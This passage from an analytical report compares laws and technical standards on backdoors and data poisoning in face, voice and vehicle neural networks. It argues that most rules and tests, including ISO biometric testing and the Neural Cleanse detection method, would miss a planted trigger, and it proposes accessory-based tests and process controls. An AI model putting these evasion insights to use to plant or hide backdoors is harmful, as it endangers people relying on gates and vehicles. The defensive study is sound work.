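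Under the recommendations, banks should trace their data to its source, check the labels, record every change and use FSTEC-certified tools to verify the integrity of data and models along the whole supply chain. When a bank assesses a supplier, it should consider whether the supplier reports where its data came from, provides a list of software components and submits the model to a bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for finding weaknesses.

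The advice on testing is weaker. Right after training, the developer should test the model for poisoning on data outside the training set. If the test data are clean, this is an ordinary acceptance test, which a network with a good backdoor will pass. If they come from the same poisoned source, they may contain the trigger with the attacker's label, in which case the tampered network's answer counts as correct.

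If the developer finds poisoning but cannot clean the data, the document suggests adding verified data and repeating the test until it finds no poisoning. The evidence that this works is mixed. Extra clean text did not protect the language models in the study by Souly and colleagues. The face networks in the study by Le Roux and colleagues, however, did not learn the backdoor when the poisoning rate was low enough, so adding a large amount of clean data might have helped. In both cases, a test that finds no poisoning is weak evidence that the added data worked.

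Some other recommendations are more useful. A bank can combine several models of different types. This resembles pairing two recognition networks, and it works if the models do not share a backdoor. If AI automatically carries out critical operations such as payments and the bank judges the risk to be high, a person should check the results and be able to change them. That person would need evidence from outside the network.

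The document also recommends contracts that make the supplier liable for security breaches and require it to report vulnerabilities and incidents promptly. Without these terms, a bank that discovers a backdoor after three years might struggle to prove that the supplier had any obligation to it.

The Bank of Russia's recommendation on trust in outside data and models refers to GOST R 59276-2020, a national standard with general provisions on establishing trust in AI systems. Such standards are normally voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory, so the recommendation alone does not oblige anyone to follow this one. Smakova and colleagues report that since 1 March 2026 the law has required microfinance organisations to identify borrowers biometrically when agreeing consumer loans online.

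### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies its main technical requirements to "high-risk" systems. These include remote biometric identification systems, which identify people without their active involvement, usually at a distance. An example is a camera network that searches a crowd for wanted persons. High-risk systems also include safety components used to manage and operate critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

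The Act expressly excludes biometric verification whose only purpose is to confirm that someone is who they claim to be. This exclusion covers most passport gates and bank systems that check a caller's voice. A factory turnstile that searches the records of all enrolled staff does identify people, but it is probably not "remote" because workers walk up to it and look into the camera.

It is debatable whether the turnstile at a power station counts as a safety component. The Act's introductory recitals describe safety components as systems that directly protect the physical integrity of infrastructure or people's health and safety, such as systems for monitoring water pressure. A turnstile that keeps saboteurs out protects the plant physically, but it does not control any of the plant's equipment. The Act applies to vehicles mainly through the separate EU law on vehicle approval.

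Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts to exploit their weaknesses. Where appropriate, they must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning (manipulation of the training set) and model poisoning (manipulation of pre-trained components). The duty falls on the provider, the company that develops the system or puts it on the market under its own name. The Act prescribes no particular test, and a provider could cite the words "where appropriate" to argue that a given test was unnecessary.

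The provider must also document where the training data came from and how it used other parties' pre-trained networks. The owner, whom the Act calls the deployer, receives instructions for use but has no general right to see the data or weights. Component suppliers must give the provider the necessary information under a written agreement. Those who publish components under a free and open-source licence are largely exempt, although a free public network is one of the easiest ways to spread a backdoor.

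Most providers of high-risk systems for infrastructure assess their own compliance. An outside body must take part in some assessments of biometric systems, for instance if the provider has not fully applied the EU's harmonised standards.

The 2026 Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as remote biometric identification and infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU product safety law. The duties generally apply to systems already on the market by then only if their design changes significantly, but systems that public authorities use must comply by a later deadline. A camera network with a backdoor, installed in 2026 by a private operator, could therefore stay outside the rules for years.

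Once the duties apply, the owner must monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and inform the provider of any serious incident. Six months of logs may record only one use of a backdoor that is used twice a year. The provider must report a serious incident to the authorities within 15 days of learning of it, or within two days if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. A provider that breaches the high-risk duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, and the higher limit applies to large companies.

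### Compensation and the NIS2 directive

Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, an injured person, such as a pedestrian hit by a vehicle, can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving negligence. The directive treats software as a product and applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. Claims are normally possible for up to ten years after the product came onto the market, or 25 years if the injury took a long time to appear.

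The manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, unless the country has excluded this defence. This is hard to prove for most product faults. A manufacturer with a tampered network could cite proofs that backdoors can be undetectable, but these mostly cover special constructions, and the claimant could reply that training records or a second network would have revealed the attack. No court seems to have decided such a case. The directive protects individuals, so a company that lost trade secrets through a backdoored gate would have to rely on its contract or national law.

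The NIS2 directive applies to essential and important entities now, through national laws, whether or not the AI Act classes their systems as high-risk. They must manage their cybersecurity risks, including those from direct suppliers, and consider how securely those suppliers develop their products. A power company could reasonably ask the maker of its gates where the weights came from, and a regulator could criticise the company for never asking. But the directive does not mention weights, training data or triggers.

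Under NIS2, the company must give an early warning within 24 hours of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification. Its management must approve the security measures and can be held liable for breaches of the directive. The maximum fine for essential entities is at least €10 million or 2% of turnover. The company is therefore answerable for failing to manage the risk of a backdoor, even if the supplier planted it.

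### The United States

The United States has no general law on the security of neural networks in critical infrastructure. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary, as is its 2025 classification of attacks on machine learning, which describes backdoor poisoning and the limits of defences against it. In May 2025, CISA, the federal agency for cybersecurity and infrastructure, published guidance on AI data security with the NSA, the FBI and foreign partners. It recommends recording where data came from and protecting it with digital signatures. *SAFE-AI*, from MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the government, builds on NIST's standards to help organisations choose security controls for AI, and lists poisoning and unclear model provenance among the risks.

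Federal agencies have firmer duties. The Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a 2025 White House memorandum, sets detailed requirements for agencies, including tests before deployment for high-impact uses such as safety-critical functions of infrastructure. These tests cover how well the system performs in its intended use and what harm it may do, so an agency could complete them without looking for a backdoor trigger. The memorandum does not apply to private power companies.

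The most relevant binding American rule covers connected passenger vehicles. In January 2025 the Commerce Department restricted the sale of those whose communication or automated driving software comes from companies with specified links to China or Russia. The software ban starts with model year 2027 and the ban on communication hardware with model year 2030. Manufacturers and importers must investigate their suppliers and submit declarations of conformity.

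The rule requires a carmaker to know who made its driving software, but not to test the software. It largely exempts open-source software unless a company has modified it for its own product without sharing the changes. A driving network from an American developer could therefore comply even if it contained a backdoor from a poisoned dataset or a public model. The rule does not cover vehicles above 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes), including heavy driverless trucks.

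If a backdoor is found in a car, the manufacturer has to recall the vehicles as it would for another safety defect. For a gate or a voice check, what the manufacturer has to do depends mainly on the contract and on state liability law.

### China

China's 2021 regulations on the protection of CII apply to operators that the authorities have identified. An operator must set up a security department, check the backgrounds of its key staff, and test its security and assess the risks at least once a year, itself or through a specialist company. It should give priority to secure and trustworthy products, and purchases that may affect national security must pass a government review. Reviewers can consider whether a product might allow outsiders to control or disrupt the infrastructure, and a backdoor in a neural network could be such a risk. But the regulations do not require the yearly tests to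 check for backdoors.

The *Measures for the Security Management of the Application of Facial Recognition Technology*, in force since 1 June 2025, mostly protect people's facial data. Organisations must have a specific purpose for using face recognition and assess its effects on privacy. They must also encrypt the data, control access to it, keep audit records and detect intrusions. Anyone who stores the facial data of 100,000 people or more must register with the authorities. If another method would serve the same purpose, face recognition must not be the only option. This helps people who do not want to use their face, but an attacker can still choose the face check.

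The measures exempt the processing of faces in China to develop the technology and train algorithms, even though poisoning happens at this stage. A user can therefore comply without knowing anything about the images used to train its network.

Operators must report serious incidents quickly, and rules in force since November 2025 set a one-hour limit for CII. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, raised the maximum fine for the most serious failures to 10 million yuan. As under NIS2, the operator is accountable to the state for its own security duties and can try to recover its losses from the supplier.

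### The rules compared

| Rules and status | Must the owner know where data and weights came from? | Must anyone test for hidden behaviour? | Who answers if a backdoor comes to light late? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia: Law 187-FZ, Order 239 and the software registers (binding) | No, although software on significant objects must be in a Russian register | No, the tests concern program code | The owner towards the state, the supplier under the contract, and anyone who knowingly planted it under criminal law |
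| Russia: Order 117 (binding for state systems) | Not expressly, but the operator must protect data, models and parameters | Not expressly, only criteria for unreliable answers | The state body or institution that operates the system |
| Russia: AI bill (draft) | For sovereign and national models, in part | Yes, for trusted models | Depends on the final text |
| Russia: Bank of Russia and GOST R 59276-2020 (advice) | Recommended | A poisoning test is recommended | The supplier, if the contract provides for it |
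| EU: AI Act (binding for high-risk systems from December 2027) | The provider must document it, while the owner has no general right to see it | The provider must take measures to detect poisoning where appropriate | Mainly the provider, with separate duties for the owner |
| EU: NIS2 (binding through national laws) | Not expressly, but the owner must assess its direct suppliers | No | The owner, including its management |
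| US: NIST and CISA (advice) | Recommended | Recommended only in general terms | Depends on contracts and state law |
| US: connected-vehicle rule (binding) | The manufacturer or importer must know of specified Chinese and Russian links | No | The manufacturer or importer for breaches of the rule, the manufacturer for recalls |
| China: CII regulations and facial recognition measures (binding) | Not expressly, but the operator should prefer trustworthy products | A yearly security test, with no express search for backdoors | The operator towards the state, the supplier under the contract |

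## What technical standards test in biometric systems and unmanned vehicles

Laws mostly leave laboratory test methods to technical standards. The standards for biometric systems cover errors in recognizing ordinary users, fakes held up to the sensor, and video or audio that an attacker feeds straight into the software. The standards for vehicles mainly cover the manufacturer's processes. None of the standards in force appears to require a search for hidden triggers. A draft European standard from May 2026 comes closest, with clauses on detecting poisoned models and testing resistance to poisoning.

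### Error rates on ordinary users

Laboratories measure error rates according to ISO/IEC 19795-1, *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), which describes three types of test. A technology test runs the matching software on stored pictures or recordings. A scenario test has volunteers use a complete system under controlled conditions, and an operational test measures a system in daily use. The laboratory reports the false match rate and the false non-match rate at each threshold it tried, along with the number, age and sex of the people tested and the time between enrolment and the later attempts. The standard sets no pass mark and discourages single summary figures such as the equal error rate, which researchers still often use for voice recognition and liveness checks.

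The time between enrolment and the test has to suit the product's intended use. The same rule would improve backdoor experiments, since Le Roux and colleagues' sticky-note attack worked far more often on pictures from the same day.

Another rule excludes from the test crew anyone whose biometric data the developer used to build or tune the system. This prevents inflated results, but it may also help hide a backdoor that lets one chosen attacker pass as one chosen victim. Such a backdoor requires both people's data to be in the training set, so the rule keeps both of them out of the test.

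The ISO/IEC standard excludes from its scope "people deliberately trying to subvert the intended operation of the biometric system", so a laboratory can follow every rule in it and still pass a tampered network.

### How many comparisons support one in 10,000

If a vendor claims a false match rate of one in 10,000, the laboratory needs 30,000 independent comparisons between different people, without a false match, to support the claim with 95% confidence. This number comes from the rule of three (3 / 0.0001 = 30,000).

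For the comparisons to be independent, each needs two people who take part in no other, or 60,000 volunteers in all. Laboratories usually compare everyone with everyone else instead. With k people this gives k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so 246 people are enough:

246 × 245 / 2 = 30,135.

The FIDO Alliance, an industry association that certifies login products, seems to have made the same calculation. The revision history in its *Biometrics Requirements* (2025) records a minimum of 245 test subjects, who form 29,890 pairs.

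These pairs overlap, which weakens the result. Each person takes part in 245 of the 30,135 comparisons, and some people's faces match others unusually often, so adding or removing one such person can change the outcome. ISO/IEC therefore considers the number of people more important than the number of comparisons. The test also needs more comparisons if the product makes mistakes. With 30 false matches in n comparisons, the standard's formula supports a claimed false match rate of 41/n, so claiming one in 10,000 would take 410,000 comparisons, or 907 people.

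Now suppose that the network has a backdoor that makes any two people match if both wear a particular pair of glasses. If w members of the crew wear them, the test contains w(w − 1)/2 triggered pairs:

| People wearing the glasses | Triggered pairs | Share of all 30,135 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 in 30,135 |
| 10 | 45 | 1 in 670 |

If nobody in the test crew wears the glasses, the test contains no triggered pair, even with a crew of 246,000. One wearer is not enough either, because the backdoor requires two. If two people wear them, the laboratory would record one false match and probably treat it as an ordinary error.

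### The best current results

NIST continually evaluates software that developers submit, using pictures they have never seen. In face recognition, the French company IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced on 13 August that it had achieved top results in the gallery-search test. According to asmag, it came first in searches of police photographs of 12 million people. On visa and border pictures, it made over 40% fewer errors than its 2025 entry. These are the company's claims, and a buyer can't work out from a relative improvement how many people the system misses. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* gives an absolute figure for February 2023, when the company's software was correct 99.88% of the time with 12 million police photographs, or about one error in 830. The best software has probably improved since.

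Checking a claimed identity is easier. In 2020 the best programs had a false non-match rate of 0.25–0.35%, according to Biometric Update's *Deep Glint and VisionLabs lead latest NIST biometric facial verification report*. The threshold allowed one false match in a million for visa pictures and one in 100,000 for police photographs. The most accurate network of Le Roux and colleagues had a false non-match rate of 8.2% at a much looser threshold. The tests used different pictures, so the figures are not directly comparable, but commercial products are probably much more accurate than the networks in backdoor experiments.

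The remaining errors come from very poor pictures, long-term ageing, children and injuries, according to slides by NIST's Grother. He advises agencies to replace old algorithms regularly. This improves accuracy, but each replacement is a new network whose origin somebody has to check.

For irises, NIST's *IREX 10*, updated on 13 October 2026, ranks programs by how often they miss an enrolled person among 500,000. NIST sets the threshold so that one search in 100 for someone who is not enrolled wrongly returns a match. If the comparisons were independent, that would be a false match rate of

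0.01 / 500,000 = 1 in 50 million

for each enrolled person. In May 2026 the company Neurotechnology led in every category, according to Biometric Update's *Neurotechnology takes top spot in NIST iris recognition evaluation*, which gives ranks but no error rates. Much depends on the camera, since discarding the worst 1% of searches reduced misses by almost 20%.

NIST ran 700,000 searches against the full gallery, which could involve up to 350 billion comparisons, but even a test of this size cannot detect a backdoor if none of the images contain the trigger.

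NIST's latest speaker recognition evaluation was in 2024. Greenberg, Diduch and colleagues (2025) report in *The 2024 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation* that 11 teams took part and that combining voice with face recognition improved results considerably. Neither that paper's abstract nor the abstract of the follow-up by Singer, Greenberg and colleagues (2026), *Analysis of the NIST 2024 Speaker Recognition Evaluation*, gives error rates. In the 2026 TidyVoice Challenge, which tests speaker verification across languages, the first team listed had an equal error rate of 1.39% on one set of recordings.

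Greenberg and colleagues also found that systems did significantly better when teams could train them on any data they liked. This gives developers a reason to collect recordings from many sources, which makes it harder to check each source for poisoning.

### Fakes and injected recordings

Laboratories test liveness checks using ISO/IEC 30107-3. They make several kinds of fake, such as printed photographs, videos on a screen and masks, and count how often the system accepts each kind. The impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) is the share of attacks in which the fake both passes as live and matches the victim. The standard describes how to test and report, but leaves laboratories and certification schemes to decide how difficult the fakes must be and how many may pass.

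The British vendor iProov (2025) says that no attack succeeded when the laboratory iBeta tested its product at Levels 1 and 2. The strength of this evidence depends on how many independent attempts the laboratory made. If 42 attempts all fail, they support an attack success rate below 7% with 95% confidence, since 0.93⁴² ≈ 0.05.

The test result also depends on which fakes the laboratory made. A laboratory that does not know the trigger will make only ordinary fakes, so it could certify a tampered check like those of Le Roux and colleagues.

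In an injection attack, the attacker bypasses the camera and feeds a video or recording directly into the software, for example through a program that imitates a phone's camera. A European technical specification, CEN/TS 18099, describes how to test whether a product detects such attacks. According to iProov's announcement, a laboratory completed this test of its product in September 2025, and the product passed at Level 4.

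Testing for injection may hinder backdoors more than liveness testing does, even though it doesn't involve examining the network's weights. An attacker who can inject a video can trigger a backdoor with faint patterns that nobody could wear. If the product accepts only pictures from a genuine camera, the trigger has to work in front of that camera.

### NIST's thresholds for logging in

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), known as SP 800-63B-4, set numerical limits. They are meant for access to US government services online and do not cover doors or border gates. The main requirements for biometrics are in section 3.2.3:

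| Subject | Requirement | Status |
|---|---|---|
| False match rate | One in 10,000 or better for all demographic groups | Mandatory |
| False non-match rate | Below 5% | Recommended |
| Liveness check | For faces | Mandatory |
| Liveness check | For irises and fingerprints | Recommended |
| IAPAR | Below 7% | Recommended |
| Voice comparison | "SHALL NOT be used" | Mandatory |

The false match rate measures how often a system accepts another person who makes no effort to resemble the user. NIST acknowledges that this rate "does not account for active impersonation attacks", and partly for this reason allows biometrics only together with a physical device, such as the user's phone. Its guidelines also ban voice comparison, which rules out backdoors in voice recognition for services that follow them, though banks elsewhere continue to use voice checks.

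A system that meets the liveness requirements may allow ten failed attempts in a row. After that it must make the user wait at least 30 seconds before each attempt, and it must disable the biometric check after 100. For an ordinary stranger, the chance of success in 100 independent attempts at one in 10,000 is

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1%.

A trigger that works only 20% of the time, like the sticky note on different days, would succeed within the first ten attempts with a probability of

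1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%.

The limits therefore suit random errors much better than backdoors. Agencies may set lower ones.

To detect injection, NIST recommends checking the integrity of the sensor and its device, for instance by accepting only known sensors. If a central server makes the comparison, NIST requires the sensor or device to be authenticated. Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision* reports that the Kantara Initiative, which certifies services against the guidelines, has published criteria for the new version, which now covers injection attacks. Neither the thresholds nor the sensor checks involve the training data or the weights.

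### Faults, limits and attacks in road vehicles

The vehicle standards each cover different ways a driverless truck might fail to brake for a cyclist. ISO charges for the full texts of its standards, but their published scopes are enough to tell which standard covers backdoors.

ISO 26262 covers faults in electrical and electronic systems, such as a memory chip losing a bit or a programming mistake in the braking software. The manufacturer rates each hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often the vehicle is in a situation where it could occur, and whether people could prevent it. Higher ratings require stricter development and testing. This rating method does not fit backdoors, even if one counts a backdoor as a fault that somebody introduced during development, because it relies on how often a situation arises and an attacker can create that situation.

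ISO 21448 applies when nothing is broken but the system does not perform well enough, for example because low sun blinds the camera. Engineers look for "triggering conditions", circumstances that start a dangerous reaction. These differ from backdoor triggers, and the standard excludes cybersecurity threats. A thorough search may still find a backdoor by accident, especially if its trigger is something common, such as the yellow clothing in Shuai and colleagues' backdoor.

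ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts both approaches to neural networks. It covers how to prepare training data and how to show that a network is safe enough for its task. It is the relevant document if the truck missed the cyclist because the training pictures included too few cyclists. It concentrates on errors and gaps in the data, but an attacker can poison even a dataset that covers every kind of road user well.

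ISO/SAE 21434 and UN Regulation 155 address deliberate attacks on vehicles. Under ISO/SAE 21434, engineers identify what an attacker might want to change in a vehicle, how the attacker could do it and how serious the result would be. They then choose protective measures and agree with suppliers on who does what. The standard does not prescribe any particular technology. In countries that apply UN Regulation 155, carmakers need a cybersecurity management system to get new vehicle types approved. They must show how they manage risks from suppliers and must test whether their security measures work.

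A backdoor falls within the scope of both documents because someone plants it deliberately. But whether anyone looks for it depends on the manufacturer's own list of threats. An engineer who thinks of false software updates and stolen keys may not consider that an employee at the firm that labels the images could plant a backdoor.

### The UN regulation on automated driving

The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted rules for driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules are not yet in force as a UN regulation. The United Nations (2026) notified the member countries of draft Regulation No. 185 on 30 July. It will take effect in January 2027 unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months of the notification.

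UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes a regulation with common safety requirements and a shared validation method for cars, buses and trucks. Its Japanese co-chair explained in March that it relies more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring of vehicles in service than on strict tests with pass marks, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. The European Commission's approval rules for fully automated vehicles take a similar approach, requiring documentation that the system is free of unreasonable risks.

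The UN drafted a parallel global technical regulation. The law firm Sidley quotes its requirement that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision" and notes that the text sets no quantitative performance requirements. A truck that swerved at a trigger and caused a collision would break this rule. The fault would be hard to detect before the crash, because the manufacturer's evidence comes from situations that somebody thought to test.

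In-service monitoring could help after the first incident, especially because the global draft also requires vehicles to store safety-related data. On 2 October 2026 the European Commission proposed adding an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Such a plan would be useful if thousands of vehicles ran the same tampered network.

### Unmanned aircraft

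The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. EASA says its rulemaking document affects manufacturers of unmanned aircraft, among others. The first proposal, NPA 2025-07, covers AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that works in a team with them (Level 2), according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. A drone that makes decisions without human supervision would probably need further rules. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

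Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* lists data governance and safety assurance throughout the system's life among the proposal's subjects. In slides from November 2025, EASA compares its objectives with the data requirements in the EU's AI Act, which include examining data for biases that could endanger people. Such an examination might reveal that a dataset has too few pictures taken in fog, but it would probably miss a backdoor, because the few poisoned pictures a backdoor needs would hardly change the dataset's balance.

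### Which documents reach the data and the model

| Document | Control of training data | Inspection of suppliers' models |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 19795-1 | No | No, testers need only scores and decisions |
| ISO/IEC 30107-3 and CEN/TS 18099 | No | No, testers attack the finished product |
| NIST SP 800-63B-4, biometric section | No | No, only tests of performance and sensor integrity |
| ISO 26262 | Not specifically | Checks on software components, aimed at faults |
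| ISO 21448 | Only where weak data make the vehicle unsafe | Only where weak performance makes it unsafe |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Yes, for quality and coverage | As part of the evidence for safety |
| ISO/SAE 21434 and UN Regulation 155 | If the manufacturer identifies the data as a target | Suppliers' security work, with no specific check of weights |
| Draft UN Regulation No. 185 | Through the manufacturer's safety management | Through the manufacturer's safety management |
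| EASA proposal | Yes, as data governance | As part of AI assurance |
| Draft European standard prEN 18282 | Yes, including measures against poisoning | Yes, including measures against poisoned models |

The last document in the table, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence*, is the only one there with a clause specifically on testing against poisoning. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC sent it out for comment in May 2026, and it is intended to support the AI Act's article on cybersecurity. They define model poisoning as an attack on a model's parameters, design, training or pre-trained parts, and note that such an attack "introduces hidden behaviour, backdoors, or degraded performance". The published table of contents includes measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control both data poisoning and model poisoning. Clause 11.4 is called "Poisoning resistance testing"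 and clause 11.9 is called "Acceptance criteria".

The public sample contains the definitions and table of contents but not the text of these clauses, which CEN and CENELEC sell. The clause titles don't show whether a tester must search a finished network for triggers. "Resistance testing" could also mean adding poisoned examples to the training data and observing whether the developer's checks remove them. That would test the developer well but would not reveal a backdoor in a base network downloaded from elsewhere.

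The introduction also makes an exception when a technique is not reasonably attainable. The provider can then use another measure and justify it in the technical documentation. This flexibility makes sense because detection methods are changing quickly, but a provider could use the exception to replace a difficult test with a supplier's written assurance. CEN and CENELEC plan to publish the standard in January 2027. It is written for high-risk systems, though makers of passport gates and other products outside that class could also apply it.

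### Process controls or a dedicated test

A manufacturer could argue that it needs no separate test for backdoors if its process controls cover the data, the training, the weights, and the software and hardware that run the network, since every backdoor has to enter through one of these. The proof that no efficient test can find some backdoors strengthens this argument, because controlling the random numbers used in training can still prevent some of them.

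In practice, the controls are rarely that complete. An auditor normally checks whether a company has a procedure and follows it. Even if a carmaker has properly approved its labelling firm, an employee there can still change the labels. Contracts may cover only the direct supplier. If that supplier started from a free public network, nobody in the chain may know who trained it. The buyer then needs evidence about the network itself, which is the main argument for a dedicated test.

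Such a test is harder to design than it sounds. A recognition network at a gate has no list of classes for a method like *Neural Cleanse* to search. A liveness check does have one, with the two classes "live" and "fake", but here the method's usual comparison breaks down. Suppose that the smallest patterns that turn every picture into "live" and "fake" cover 20 and 100 pixels. The median is 60, and both sizes are 40 away from it. The median distance is therefore also 40, and each class gets the value

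40 / (1.4826 × 40) ≈ 0.67.

Any two different trigger sizes give the same result, so neither class can exceed the alarm level of 2, however small its trigger is. As with a gate's recognition network, the laboratory would need clean networks of the same design for comparison.

Given these limits, no laboratory should certify that a network is free of backdoors, and security has to rely mainly on process controls. These should explicitly cover the origin of the base network and the training data, which ISO/SAE 21434 and UN Regulation 155 leave to the manufacturer's judgement. A dedicated backdoor test is still worth adding, because data poisoning requires the least access of the attack routes, and Goldwasser and colleagues expect it to leave detectable traces. The laboratory could plant known backdoors in copies of the vendor's network and publish how many its method finds and how often it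 wrongly flags a clean copy, so that buyers know which attacks the test covers.

For face recognition, part of such a test would need no access to the weights. ISO/IEC 19795-1 already allows a laboratory to vary one factor on purpose, so it could photograph all 246 volunteers wearing the same accessory, such as glasses or a hat, and repeat this with others. Each accessory would give 30,135 comparisons in which both people wear it, so ten would give about 300,000 comparisons from 2,460 pictures. The test would find a backdoor only if its trigger resembled one of the ten accessories, but it would also reveal clean networks that mistake people in glasses for one another, as one did in experiments by Le Roux and colleagues. The laboratory should change the accessories regularly and keep the list secret, as NIST does with its test pictures, or an attacker will choose one that is not on it.
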